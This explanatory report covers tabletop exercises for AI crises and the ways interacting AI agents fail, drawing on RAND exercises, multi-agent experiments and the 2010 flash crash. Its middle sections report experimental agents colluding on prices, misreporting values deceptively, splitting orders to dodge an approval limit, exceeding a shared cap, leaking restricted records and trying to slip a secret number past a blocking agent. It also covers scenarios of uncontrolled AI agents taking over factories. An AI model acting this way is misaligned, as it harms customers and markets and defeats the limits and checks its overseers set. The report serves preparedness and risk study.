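# Tabletop exercises for policymakers and supervisors on unforeseen AI crises and failures of interacting AI agents

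## What is a tabletop exercise, and what would count as an AI black swan?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an invented crisis, without moving equipment or switching off real systems. Emergency services, armies and banks have long rehearsed floods, wars and market crashes this way. More recently, researchers, governments and financial authorities have used the method for crises involving artificial intelligence (AI). Their scenarios include AI systems that escape human control and cyberattacks that criminals carry out with AI models. They can also cover problems that arise when many AI agents, meaning programs that act on their own towards a goal, affect one another.

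A common American reference is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It separates exercises based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletops and games) from those that require a response in real time (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). For a tabletop, the agency wants an experienced facilitator and a "no-fault environment", so that players can make a bad decision without being penalized.

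### The parts of an exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a two-hour AI exercise with all the usual parts. The exercise belongs to a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise with different players.

The scenario is the invented crisis. In this one, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, water systems and power systems, 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, and the US government cannot tell who did it. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the world is the same as today except where the script changes it. Ten to 16 players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. They represent the interests of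 their assigned posts without imitating any real officeholder. The facilitator, whose job is to draw out responses, plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

Play proceeds in turns, each covering a set period of scenario time. At the start of a turn, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions and then argue about what to recommend. The second turn begins a week later in the scenario with a large inject, the organisers' word for new information. The players learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls, and that these agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. An inject can also be as small as a phone call from a journalist.

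Meanwhile a notetaker silently records what the players discuss and what they seem to need. CISA (2020), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, tells evaluators at its tabletops not to prompt players and to pass any question to the facilitator. Straight after play, the players hold a closing discussion, which American organisers call a hot wash, about whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well and where the gaps were. FEMA's *Hot Wash* explains that organisers can use those remarks, along with written feedback forms, in the after-action report. That report records what players did, which gaps appeared and what needs fixing. FEMA attaches an improvement plan to it, with corrective actions to track until they are finished.

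A much smaller version fits into an hour. In the Australian government's *Test your scenario* (2026), the briefing takes ten minutes, a first discussion ten, injects thirty, and agreeing on actions the last ten. Its best advice is to follow up on vague answers. If a player says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The guide also advises facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to who decides. That is sensible for a management team with only an hour, but it would be a handicap in a crisis where the right decision depends on how the AI works.

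### Neighbouring methods

A wargame has opposing sides. In the original form, two teams fought over a map and each had to respond to the other's moves, whereas players in a tabletop exercise usually respond to the organisers' script. When RAND researchers planned a study of nuclear proliferation, they considered both designs but rejected two-sided gaming because each game might run differently, making the players' choices hard to compare (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993, *"The Day After..." Study*). Running the games would also have distracted the team from observing them. An event's name doesn't reliably show which design it uses, since people at RAND have called the AGI series both "exercises" and "games".

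A drill checks one function by having people perform it. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* describes a hazardous-materials crew that has just shut a leaking valve on an ammonia truck and is going through decontamination. A tabletop exercise on the same accident could test whether people knew whom to call, but not whether the crew could close the valve. Some exercises are also too large for a tabletop format. In June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in a two-day European rehearsal of attacks on ports and railways, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026).

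A stress test assesses whether firms or a whole system would withstand a specified severe shock. A bank supervisor might specify a scenario in which house prices fall by a third and unemployment doubles, and each bank would then calculate whether its capital could absorb the losses. The resulting figures reveal little about how the people in charge would behave in a crisis.

A computer simulation can run without human players. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, wrote programs that took the place of the Soviet or American leadership. For each program, they started with an "image" of how those leaders decide and then turned it into code. Researchers can rerun such a program as often as they like, but its simulated leaders will follow the image they were given.

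### Training, testing and discovery

People hold tabletops for three different reasons, and a session that succeeds at one of them can fail at another.

An exercise meant to train people should be judged by whether the players leave with a better understanding of their own duties and of whom they would have to call. The organisers do not need to learn anything, and a scenario with well-known right answers may be the best choice.

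To test a plan, the organisers set objectives in advance and compare what happens with them. A session in which the plan fails has served its purpose. For many AI crises, however, there is no plan to test. Smith and colleagues write that the players in RAND's exercise wanted a procedure for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, but said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one.

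That leaves discovery, the search for what nobody has thought of. There is no answer key for this kind of exercise. Millot and colleagues called their nuclear project "fundamentally exploratory" and claimed no statistical weight for its findings; they believed only that they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington. An exercise succeeds if it raises an issue or option the organisers did not already have, which is hard to establish unless they wrote down beforehand what they expected. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) concede in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that a role-play may yield no new insight, or one of no use.

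The aims of training and discovery conflict in practice. A trainer can reasonably nudge a struggling group towards the right answer, but a facilitator who does so in an exploratory session will get the organisers' own ideas back. If participants move through the exercise smoothly and confidently, that is a good sign for training but probably a bad one for discovery.

### Black swans and known risks

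Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former trader who gave the term "black swan" its current meaning, lists three attributes of such an event in the *Prologue to The Black Swan*. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". Its impact is extreme. And afterwards people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The term is often used more loosely to mean any disaster.

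A great earthquake under a city on a known fault meets only the condition about impact. Geologists can estimate how often the fault slips, engineers design buildings for the shaking, and insurers price the risk, so little about the earthquake is a surprise except its date.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on what people expected. Avin and colleagues describe black swans as unprecedented events of low probability and high impact that the usual forecasting techniques miss. The low probability requirement is doubtful, even though Taleb himself sums up his first attribute as "rarity". An event that nobody imagined may have been quite likely all along, since nobody had worked out the odds.

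By Taleb's standard, the best-known AI exercises do not rehearse black swans. Smith and colleagues chose a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and nobody can readily stop them, because people regularly discuss it as a national security risk. A later set of exercises for European officials featured criminals who exploit a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the designers worked from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes risks that experts had already named. Such crises fall between earthquakes and black swans because they have no long record from which to compute a frequency, but people who follow the subject can already imagine them.

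An AI black swan would be a crisis missing from all such accounts, with consequences on the scale of a financial crash or a power supply failure, and an explanation that seemed obvious to everyone a month later. It is unclear whether anyone can script one, since writing it down is a way of foreseeing it. Even a scenario that came close might well strike the players as silly. Avin and colleagues cite a finding that readers reject predictions that differ from their own, but accept historical outcomes they would have dismissed as forecasts.

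### Failures without a culprit

Suppose an accident blocks a motorway, and thousands of drivers use their navigation apps to find a way round. The apps all send them down the same side road through a village. Within minutes the village is jammed and an ambulance cannot get out. No app has a bug and nobody has hacked anything. An engineer who inspected any one phone would find a reasonable route, computed correctly from the information available at the time.

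This is an interaction failure, meaning harm that arises from how several agents affect one another, even if each works as intended. Some researchers call it multi-agent emergence. AI agents that trade, set prices or order stock can cause similar harm, and in more ways than this one. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may persist as agents spread through economic and technical systems. He includes "contagion effects" among the harms, alongside accidents and misuse.

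Exercises about attackers or rogue systems are poor preparation for this. In all four of RAND's runs, the players discussed who was behind the attack, and Smith and colleagues found that almost everything else depended on the answer. Players wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves if China was responsible, but wanted China's help within days if it was a rogue AI. In the jammed village, there is no useful answer to who did it, and a crisis team that insisted on one before acting would lose critical time. Interaction failures are not black swans by definition, since people now write about them as a class, but a particular combination of agents could still produce one.

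### Who needs to be in the room

Policymakers are the ministers, legislators and senior officials who make law and policy and decide what a government does in a crisis. Supervisors here are public authorities that oversee regulated firms, such as a bank supervisor or a market authority. Their powers rarely overlap. A bank supervisor can demand data from a bank immediately but may have no authority over the company that built the bank's AI model. A minister may be able to summon that company but does not see the bank's trades.

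Avin and colleagues use the policy scholar Edward Parson's three conditions for when role-play is worth the effort: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. An AI crisis plausibly meets all three. For the same reason, Smith and colleagues invited people from the US departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies.

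Companies belong in these exercises because they have knowledge and control needed to respond to an AI crisis. RAND's American players observed that AI talent sits mostly in the private sector, that the owners of affected networks would have the information about what an AI was doing, and that a selective shutdown would need those owners' help. Shamir and colleagues report that in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members, governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share.

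Yet AI companies were largely absent from these exercises. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in RAND's four runs, and analysts from RAND and other research bodies filled the other 33. Players could say that they would need an AI company's cooperation, but they could not find out how the company would respond when they asked for it.

### From Prussian maps to AI role-play

Serious role-play began in the late eighteenth century, when the Prussian military used it as a safe way to teach strategy. The British army adopted it a century later, and during the Cold War it expanded to cover diplomacy and nuclear escalation. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two divisions at RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. The mathematical analysts tried and failed to put human behaviour into a form that would fit the tables of game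 theory. The social scientists built their own game in response, and universities and the State Department adopted their model.

The Day After method, which RAND now uses for AI, dates from the 1993 nuclear study. The Soviet Union had just broken up, and the US Air Force wanted to know how Washington might respond to new nuclear powers. Millot and colleagues had groups of six to 12 people act as advisers to the president. They chose this over a literature review, which would have captured only the views of people who publish, and over a questionnaire, because they worried that percentages would suggest more precision than they could claim. Each group worked through three steps and ended each one with a memo to the president. In "The Day Of", the nuclear balance changes. In "The Day After", someone has used a nuclear weapon. "The Day Before" goes back months or years, and the group considers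 what policies adopted now would make the crisis less likely or less harmful. In all, 239 people took part in at least one of four scenarios.

Two years later RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks, which were then about as unfamiliar to senior officials as AI agents are now. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe a crisis scenario involving Iran that they revised between sessions from January to June 1995. More than 170 people played, including chief executives from the information-systems industry, whose counterparts are missing from the recent AI runs. In most groups, players came to see the threat as more serious during the session. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers admitted to packing "high end" versions of the threats they had come across into one short period. The AGI series uses the method's first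 two steps as its turns and ends by reviewing the players' first decisions, but only some sessions also cover what anyone could have done beforehand.

Role-play about AI itself came later. When Avin and colleagues published in 2020, they knew of no earlier use of the technique in studies of AI's future, and they had already held more than 30 events with between three and 70 players. In the loose early version, people chose their own roles, from presidents to campaigners, and played four to eight turns of a year or two each. The facilitator decided the results of their actions, sometimes with a random number generator, so the outcome depended heavily on one person's view of the world. The debrief afterwards was partly a chance for players to dispute that view. A tighter version had eight fixed roles, in the American and Chinese governments and at Alphabet and Tencent, and used dice to settle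 whether research succeeded. Many players had at least some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but far fewer knew this about the head of an AI laboratory.

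## How can AI agents that work well alone fail together?

To write a believable crisis about interacting agents, organisers need a chain of events in which each step makes sense. They can draw on *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The paper describes six ways a group of agents can fail: errors cascade, messages go wrong, agents share the same blind spots, they conform to one another, they misjudge what other agents know or will do, and their goals conflict. It covers agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that all belong to one organisation.

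Reid and colleagues work through an invented example of each failure mode. In July 2025 they knew of no spectacular public failure, though they expected one soon.

Two later studies provide numbers. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of 15 simulated situations, mostly with three to ten runs of each version. It names the models for only some of the tests (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), all well behind the best models of late 2026. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, October 2026) reports on five simulated office workflows, with 1,020 main runs on ten mostly newer models from seven companies.

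### Errors that pass from agent to agent

A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes others, and it can begin with an ordinary mistake. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart, reading 10,500 units as 105,000. The purchasing agent places rush orders for materials to match. A planning agent sees the high forecast and the incoming materials, and rearranges the factory. A logistics agent then books trucks and warehouses in three states. The error now looks better supported than it did at the start, because three departments have acted on it.

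Strictly speaking, one agent here did not work as intended. The interaction made the damage larger because the purchasing agent did not question a tenfold jump in orders, as a human buyer might have. The warning signs are simple: a request very different from past requests, or a shipment larger than the factory could produce. A fixed rule can catch either one without any AI.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment by Barrak that supports the general pattern. A planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the executor and critic corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

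A trading test by Huang and colleagues is harder to interpret. A client gave a line of three agents a bad instruction, such as never to sell a certain share. The company's chief executive then resigned over an accounting scandal, the share price collapsed, and the exchange halted trading. In 12 runs with two such instructions, the agents changed course early only once. But Huang and colleagues report no runs in which a single agent received the same instructions, so the failure to change course may have nothing to do with the number of agents.

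There is also one observed case, from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. Reid and colleagues describe how the agents accepted a single fabrication, came to treat it as established fact and then defended it against correction. The episode shows that running agents can fail this way, but because the AI Village is a demonstration and not a business, it doesn't show how much such a failure would cost a company.

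### Messages that change meaning on the way

Another example from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues involves an electricity company with one agent that manages the grid and another that writes public announcements. During a blackout, the grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", which to an engineer means that it is no longer about to fail. In public relations the word means that the problem is over, so the second agent tells residents that power is back and that they can use it normally. Thousands of people switch on their appliances, and the weakened substation fails again. This is a purer interaction failure than the misread chart, because both agents used the word correctly by the standards of their own field.

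Ma and colleagues built a similar test around a sales discount. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support 18% off, but that the pricing committee had not approved it. A summary left out the lack of approval. The customer database then recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. Across 150 runs, 38 final emails misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval, and each of the ten models produced at least one such email. Handoffs introduced wrong information in 96 cases, but later steps kept it from reaching the customer in 60 of them.

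Results were worse in an advertising test by Huang and colleagues. An engineer agent interpreted a technical report, a designer agent turned that interpretation into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished it. Each saw only the previous agent's text. GPT-5 then graded how far the result strayed from the original report on a scale of 1 to 10, where 4 to 6 meant that important limits were missing and 7 or 8 meant severe inaccuracy. Average scores for the five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. The test had no single-agent comparison, and one agent writing alone might well exaggerate too.

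The same study does compare GPT-4o alone with a line of agents on a different problem, the failure to ask for clarification. When a user requested a trip to "Springfield", GPT-4o on its own asked which of the many American Springfields the user meant. When GPT-4o served as the planner in a line of agents, it picked one, and the booking agents went ahead. The line never asked for clarification on any of four ambiguous requests, each run three times. The cause may be the planner's job description (turn requests into instructions) more than the presence of other agents.

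The simplest remedy is to replace free text with a form. If the form has a field for the departure airport and the field is empty, the booking agent has a reason to stop. Warning signs include a word that two departments use differently, agents that almost never ask questions, and a status that becomes more definite from one document to the next although nobody has made a decision. Support for this mechanism is comparatively broad and includes evidence from outside purpose-built tests. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites an empirical study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents.

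### One model behind many agents

Suppose a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, and all five are versions of the same language model. Criminals find a phrase that the model reliably misreads. All five agents approve a fraudulent transaction that uses it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. It is a case of shared dependence, the reliance of many users on the same model, supplier or data, and it can happen without any communication between the agents.

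A more worrying version of this example for a supervisor has ten banks instead of five agents, and each bank's agent gets 1% of inputs wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly five agents err on the same input is 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five banks out of ten. Adding the chances for six or more brings the total to about 2.4 in 100 million. If all ten banks use the same model and their agents always err together, the chance that five or more err is 1 in 100, about 400,000 times higher.

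No bank could detect the difference by testing its own agent, because the agent errs 1% of the time in both cases. The average number of errors across the ten banks is also the same. Someone would have to see all ten banks' errors to tell that they now happen together.

The calculation assumes that the same input reaches every bank and that all the agents have the same error rate. It also assumes that "as a unit" is literally true, whereas real banks add their own instructions and checks. But even if only a tenth of each agent's errors come from a common flaw and the rest are independent, all ten fail together about once in 1,000 inputs, which is still roughly 40,000 times the independent figure. Nor is 1% a safe guess during an attack or a market panic, because error rates are measured on ordinary inputs and these events produce unusual ones.

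Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues, whose work Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models that erred at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time. This correlation has been measured on test questions, but the inference that it could make several firms fail on the same day is still theoretical.

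If agents disagree about familiar kinds of fraud but all agree about a kind that is new to all of them, that is a warning sign, because their agreement probably reflects shared training. A cautious government can create the same problem by standardising on one model so that it has only one to test, since every department then inherits that model's flaws.

### Agreement that adds no evidence

Conformity looks similar from outside, since the agents again agree on a wrong answer, but here they talk each other into it. Making agents vote before they see each other's answers prevents conformity, but it doesn't fix a flaw they all share. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues treat shared models and conformity as two routes to a single failure, "false consensus".

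In a medical test by Huang and colleagues, five agents worked in sequence on a treatment plan. The second recommended the correct treatment according to clinical guidelines. The third, instructed to act as a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. When the last two agents' instructions didn't mention seniority, the final plan was right in all ten runs. When their instructions added that the clinician was highly experienced, along with a reminder that authorities can be mistaken, the final plan was wrong in all ten. Because the result depended entirely on one line of text, the test shows that the effect exists but is a poor guide to how often a hospital would see it.

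Ma and colleagues found a smaller effect with many more runs. Reviewer agents had to establish the cause of an incident after someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The reviewers blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when that person was an intern, and in 20% when it was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the evidence records in the vice-president runs. Four of the ten models never blamed the supplier. In a follow-up of 48 runs that separated rank from power, the title alone did not increase errors, but power over the reviewer raised them by 25 percentage points. With so few runs, that increase could still be chance (p = 0.07).

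In another test by Huang and colleagues, seven agents that relied on popular news sources and three that checked specialist sources advised a summarising agent on whether a story was true. The story was false, but the summariser called it true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the majority. But in four of those six runs, more of the agents' judgments were "fake" than "true", so the summariser was not following a majority count. The prestige of the outlets may have misled it instead.

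All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. In a working system, an auditor could compare how often agents criticise each other with how often they agree, and check whether an agent drops a correct answer after the others have spoken. The fall in evidence-gathering that Ma and colleagues recorded may be a more useful sign, because an auditor can see it before anyone knows the right answer.

### Bad guesses about other agents

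Agents often need something like what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants and is likely to do. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer's forecasting agent detects a craze for old games consoles and predicts that demand will rise by 300%. The stock agent orders a huge quantity, assuming that prices will stay the same. The pricing agent, using the same forecast, raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. Each decision would have been defensible if the other agent had done nothing.

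Reid and colleagues propose a test for this. Before each move, every agent writes down what it expects the others to do, and the organisers compare these forecasts with what happens. A widening gap between the forecasts and the actual moves is the warning sign. The method would be easy to use with human players in a tabletop exercise, who also make unstated assumptions about what other ministries are doing.

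In two of the workflows that Ma and colleagues tested, agents made a misplaced assumption of this kind. In the first, an agent passed a user's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records and relayed the answer. Information reached people who had no right to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a channel for checking what the user was allowed to see, but it didn't use it to ask in any of the runs. In the second, agents had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer. In 149 of 240 runs, they bypassed the reviewer with access to the necessary company policy, and the reviews were then less likely to find the decisive flaw. Confident claims could influence the choice of reviewer more than actual capability did. Removing time pressure helped more than any other change the researchers tried.

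Companies could already repair these failures without better models. When Ma and colleagues passed the user's permissions along with the question, the leak did not recur in 20 new runs. Similar repairs to all five workflows cut the targeted failures to 3 in 100 runs. However, the retest used only one model set-up, and fresh audits of the repaired workflows found 30 other problems, so the improvement applies only to the targeted failures.

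### Goals that collide, and sellers that collude

Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which one agent must keep a shop from running out of stock and another must tie up as little cash as possible. The stock agent orders three months' supply, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent responds by marking every order "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents still meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

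That example is invented, but Ma and colleagues produced a milder version in an experiment. Five customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to an individual limit, and a company-wide cap limited the total to $40 a quarter. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each could look up earlier payments. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, they paid out more and checked less.

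A test of shared computing power by Huang and colleagues gives a simple example. Five agents share a server with 20 units of capacity, and each may request between 2 and 8. If the total request T exceeds 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/T)². When all five ask for 4, the total is exactly 20 and each gets 4. When all five ask for 8, T is 40, the multiplier is a quarter, and each gets only 2. Yet an agent that asks for less while the others ask for 8 gets even less than 2. Huang and colleagues tried telling the agents to put their own work first, to put the system first, or to weigh the two as they saw fit. The last two instructions reduced the overload, but none of the three eliminated it.

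Several of their other tests point the same way:

- Three agents had to divide three tasks among themselves within five rounds. They failed in 9 of 18 runs, and in all three runs where two of the tasks were plainly unattractive.
- Three agents queued for a processor with 20 cheap hours, when they needed 30 between them. An agent that finished a stage could move another to the front. In four of six runs, the first agent used this to help the third one past the second. When the favour was free, the pair tended to take all the cheap hours. An $80 fee mostly ended the alliance.
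- A drone that could see a whole map had to tell its partner which squares were valuable. It misreported values in all eight runs, 56% of them on average. Huang and colleagues read this as strategic deception, but they ran no version without a selfish incentive, so some of it may be plain error.

Collusion interests regulators most, because sellers' software could keep prices high with no human agreement to prosecute. Huang and colleagues had three seller agents with costs of 10 set prices over ten rounds. The cheapest seller won the sale in each round, so competition should have pushed prices down to about 10. They counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed high, with 15 as the threshold. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and three of five when they were given a patient, long-term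 "personality" as well. These results show that collusion can happen, but four collusive runs in 15, in such an erratic pattern, are too few to estimate how often. "Tacit collusion" is also too mild a term, because the sellers could message each other, and in one run they wrote openly of avoiding "any unnecessary competition", which a competition lawyer would recognise as a cartel.

Huang and colleagues asked one agent to pass a secret number to another while a third blocked anything numerical, and the pair failed in all ten runs. Those agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old, so the result is weak evidence that stronger models would also fail. In a warehouse test where an idle agent lost points, GPT-4o mini always kept to its assigned job, whereas the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash took over another agent's job in nine runs out of ten. Whether helping a slow agent counts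 as a failure is debatable, but more capable models may be quicker to find actions the designer did not anticipate.

A clear sign of conflicting goals is that each agent's own results look good while the overall result gets worse. Other signs are orders that cluster just below an approval limit and prices that rise together even though costs have not risen.

A manager who sees this inside one company can change the rules, but when the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with the authority to do so. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues sorts systems by whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or no common authority exists. A firm can move from the first situation to the third without noticing, for example when a customer sends their own AI agent to the firm's help desk. Most of the experiments above concern the first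 situation, while many of the failures that would involve a government, including herding among AI trading agents, occur between agents with separate owners.

### How large does a cascade get?

In a simple model, each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). This total rises from 2 when R is 0.5 to 20 when R is 0.95.

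The total number of failures rises much faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds five. If R reaches 1, the total has no limit, and the cascade can continue until no agents are left to fail or someone cuts the connections.

Averages are also misleading here. Assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. At R = 0.95, 39% of cascades then stop at the first failure, but the standard deviation of the total number of failures is about 87, more than four times the mean. A supervisor watching such a system would see a long series of harmless incidents and eventually a very large one, so the harmless ones would be a poor reason for confidence.

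The formula assumes that R stays constant, that there are always more agents left to fail, and that nobody intervenes. It overestimates in a small network because the agents run out. It may underestimate in a panic because R can rise as the cascade proceeds.

None of the experiments above measures R. The closest measure they offer is the share of errors that get through a fixed chain of agents. In the restricted-records workflow that Ma and colleagues tested, the relaying agent passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures that the specialist made, or 96%. In the discount workflow, 36 of 96 errors got through, or 38%. The difference between these workflows, which were part of the same study and used largely the same models, suggests that R depends heavily on how people connect the agents.

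### The flash crash of 2010

Evidence from real deployments is scarce, perhaps partly because few companies yet connect their agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in finance, insurance, online retail and other sectors, and concluded that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents, but these mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety. The best documented precedent comes from an older kind of software.

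On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

The staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their account that September. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments and avoid holding large positions, were among the early buyers, but they soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the market's volume, and because the selling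 program set its pace by volume, it sold faster even though there were hardly any new buyers. At 2:45 an automatic rule at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically, as designed, because such sharp price moves might mean that the data were wrong. With those firms no longer trading, the only quotes left for some orders were placeholders at which nobody had expected to trade, and shares in sound companies traded for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

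On this account, the crash is close to a textbook example of an interaction failure. Selling in proportion to volume was a common technique, and a supervisor would want a system to stop when its data look wrong. The five-second halt was a crude safeguard, but it could interrupt the crash without anyone knowing who or what was responsible.

But people still dispute the causes. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the investment company's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling, and that it sold more than half of the contracts as prices were rising again. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used the exchange's records and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. That fits with the programs working as intended, but it also means they did nothing special to steady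 the market.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, on the day of the crash and on other days. This deception, known as spoofing, makes other traders believe that prices are about to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. The futures regulator alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who reconstructed the order book, thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. Even if Sarao helped to start the fall, his orders alone can't explain why some shares traded for a penny, which required many other programs reacting to one another.

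The 2010 investigators had time-stamped records of orders and trades but still needed almost five months to produce a full account. Investigators of a failure among language-model agents could have less evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that each agent in such a system may hold only part of the context and reasoning, and that there may be no single record of the whole.

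## How do you write a scenario for something nobody has foreseen?

Writing a scenario that nobody has foreseen is literally impossible, because its author has foreseen whatever is in it. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in a 1987 essay on war games, writing that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (the essay is quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020).

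Schelling's "impossibility theorem" is that a person cannot list the things that would never occur to them. The limit is different for each person, so something that would never occur to a bank supervisor may be an ordinary worry for a hospital pharmacist. Schelling used the theorem to defend games, because other players act for reasons that an analyst working alone would not think of. A tabletop exercise in which one group responds to a script has less of this benefit than a game with opposing sides, so its organisers need other ways to find scenarios they would not think of themselves.

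### Is it enough to surprise the players?

Organisers usually say they don't have to predict the event. An exercise can still surprise its players, and practising with one surprise may help them handle the next.

The claim about surprise is well supported. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), researchers put pilots through unexpected events in a flight simulator. Although the pilots knew they were in a simulator, the more an event startled them, the more slowly they responded to a second task based on sounds.

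Supervisors can also build surprise into an exercise. In May 2026 the Bank of England ran a live simulation in which insurers had to respond to a series of disasters in real time. Insurance Business' *London insurers face live PRA stress test* quotes Nafisah Hussain of the IUA, a trade body for London insurers, as saying that neither the firms nor the supervisor's team running the test knew the scenarios in advance. But *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) reports that by September the industry was asking for a rethink and complaining of heavy reporting demands.

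There is less evidence that practice improves performance in real emergencies. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (2023) recommends training pilots on varied, unexpected scenarios because this might reduce their fear response. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is not evidence that pilots trained this way cope better in real emergencies. Unlike a pilot, who has one aircraft and a known set of controls, a minister in an AI crisis may not know which organisation can intervene.

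General habits can also do harm in the wrong crisis, as looking for a culprit would in the village jammed by navigation apps. To teach habits that work across many crises, organisers need a wide range of scenarios, so they still have to write some for events nobody has foreseen. The methods below make this easier by having the author choose only part of the event and work out the rest.

### Working back from the outcome

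Scenario writers can start with an unacceptable outcome when they cannot think of a cause. Supervisors do this in reverse stress tests, which begin with a loss and work back to a scenario that could produce it.

The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a test of 110 banks. The ECB told each bank to assume that its core capital ratio, which compares its most reliable capital with its risk-weighted assets, had fallen by at least three percentage points. The typical fall had been about 2.25 to 2.5 points in years when a European country's banks lost capital. Each bank then invented a geopolitical crisis that would cause a fall this large, traced the effects through markets, the wider economy, and physical or cyber security, and listed how it would respond, assuming no new government aid.

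The banks came up with a wide variety of crises, but many were already in the news, such as an escalation of the war in Ukraine, tension over Taiwan and trade disputes between China and the United States. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East. Even when the outcome is fixed, people evidently still tend to take causes from the news.

The more useful discovery concerned the banks' responses, which the ECB warned might work less well if many banks took them at once. To save capital, 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends, 50% to reduce or stop new business, and 40% to sell loans or other assets. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but forty-odd banks cannot all sell to one another. No bank had written this problem into its scenario, and only someone who had read all the plans could have found it.

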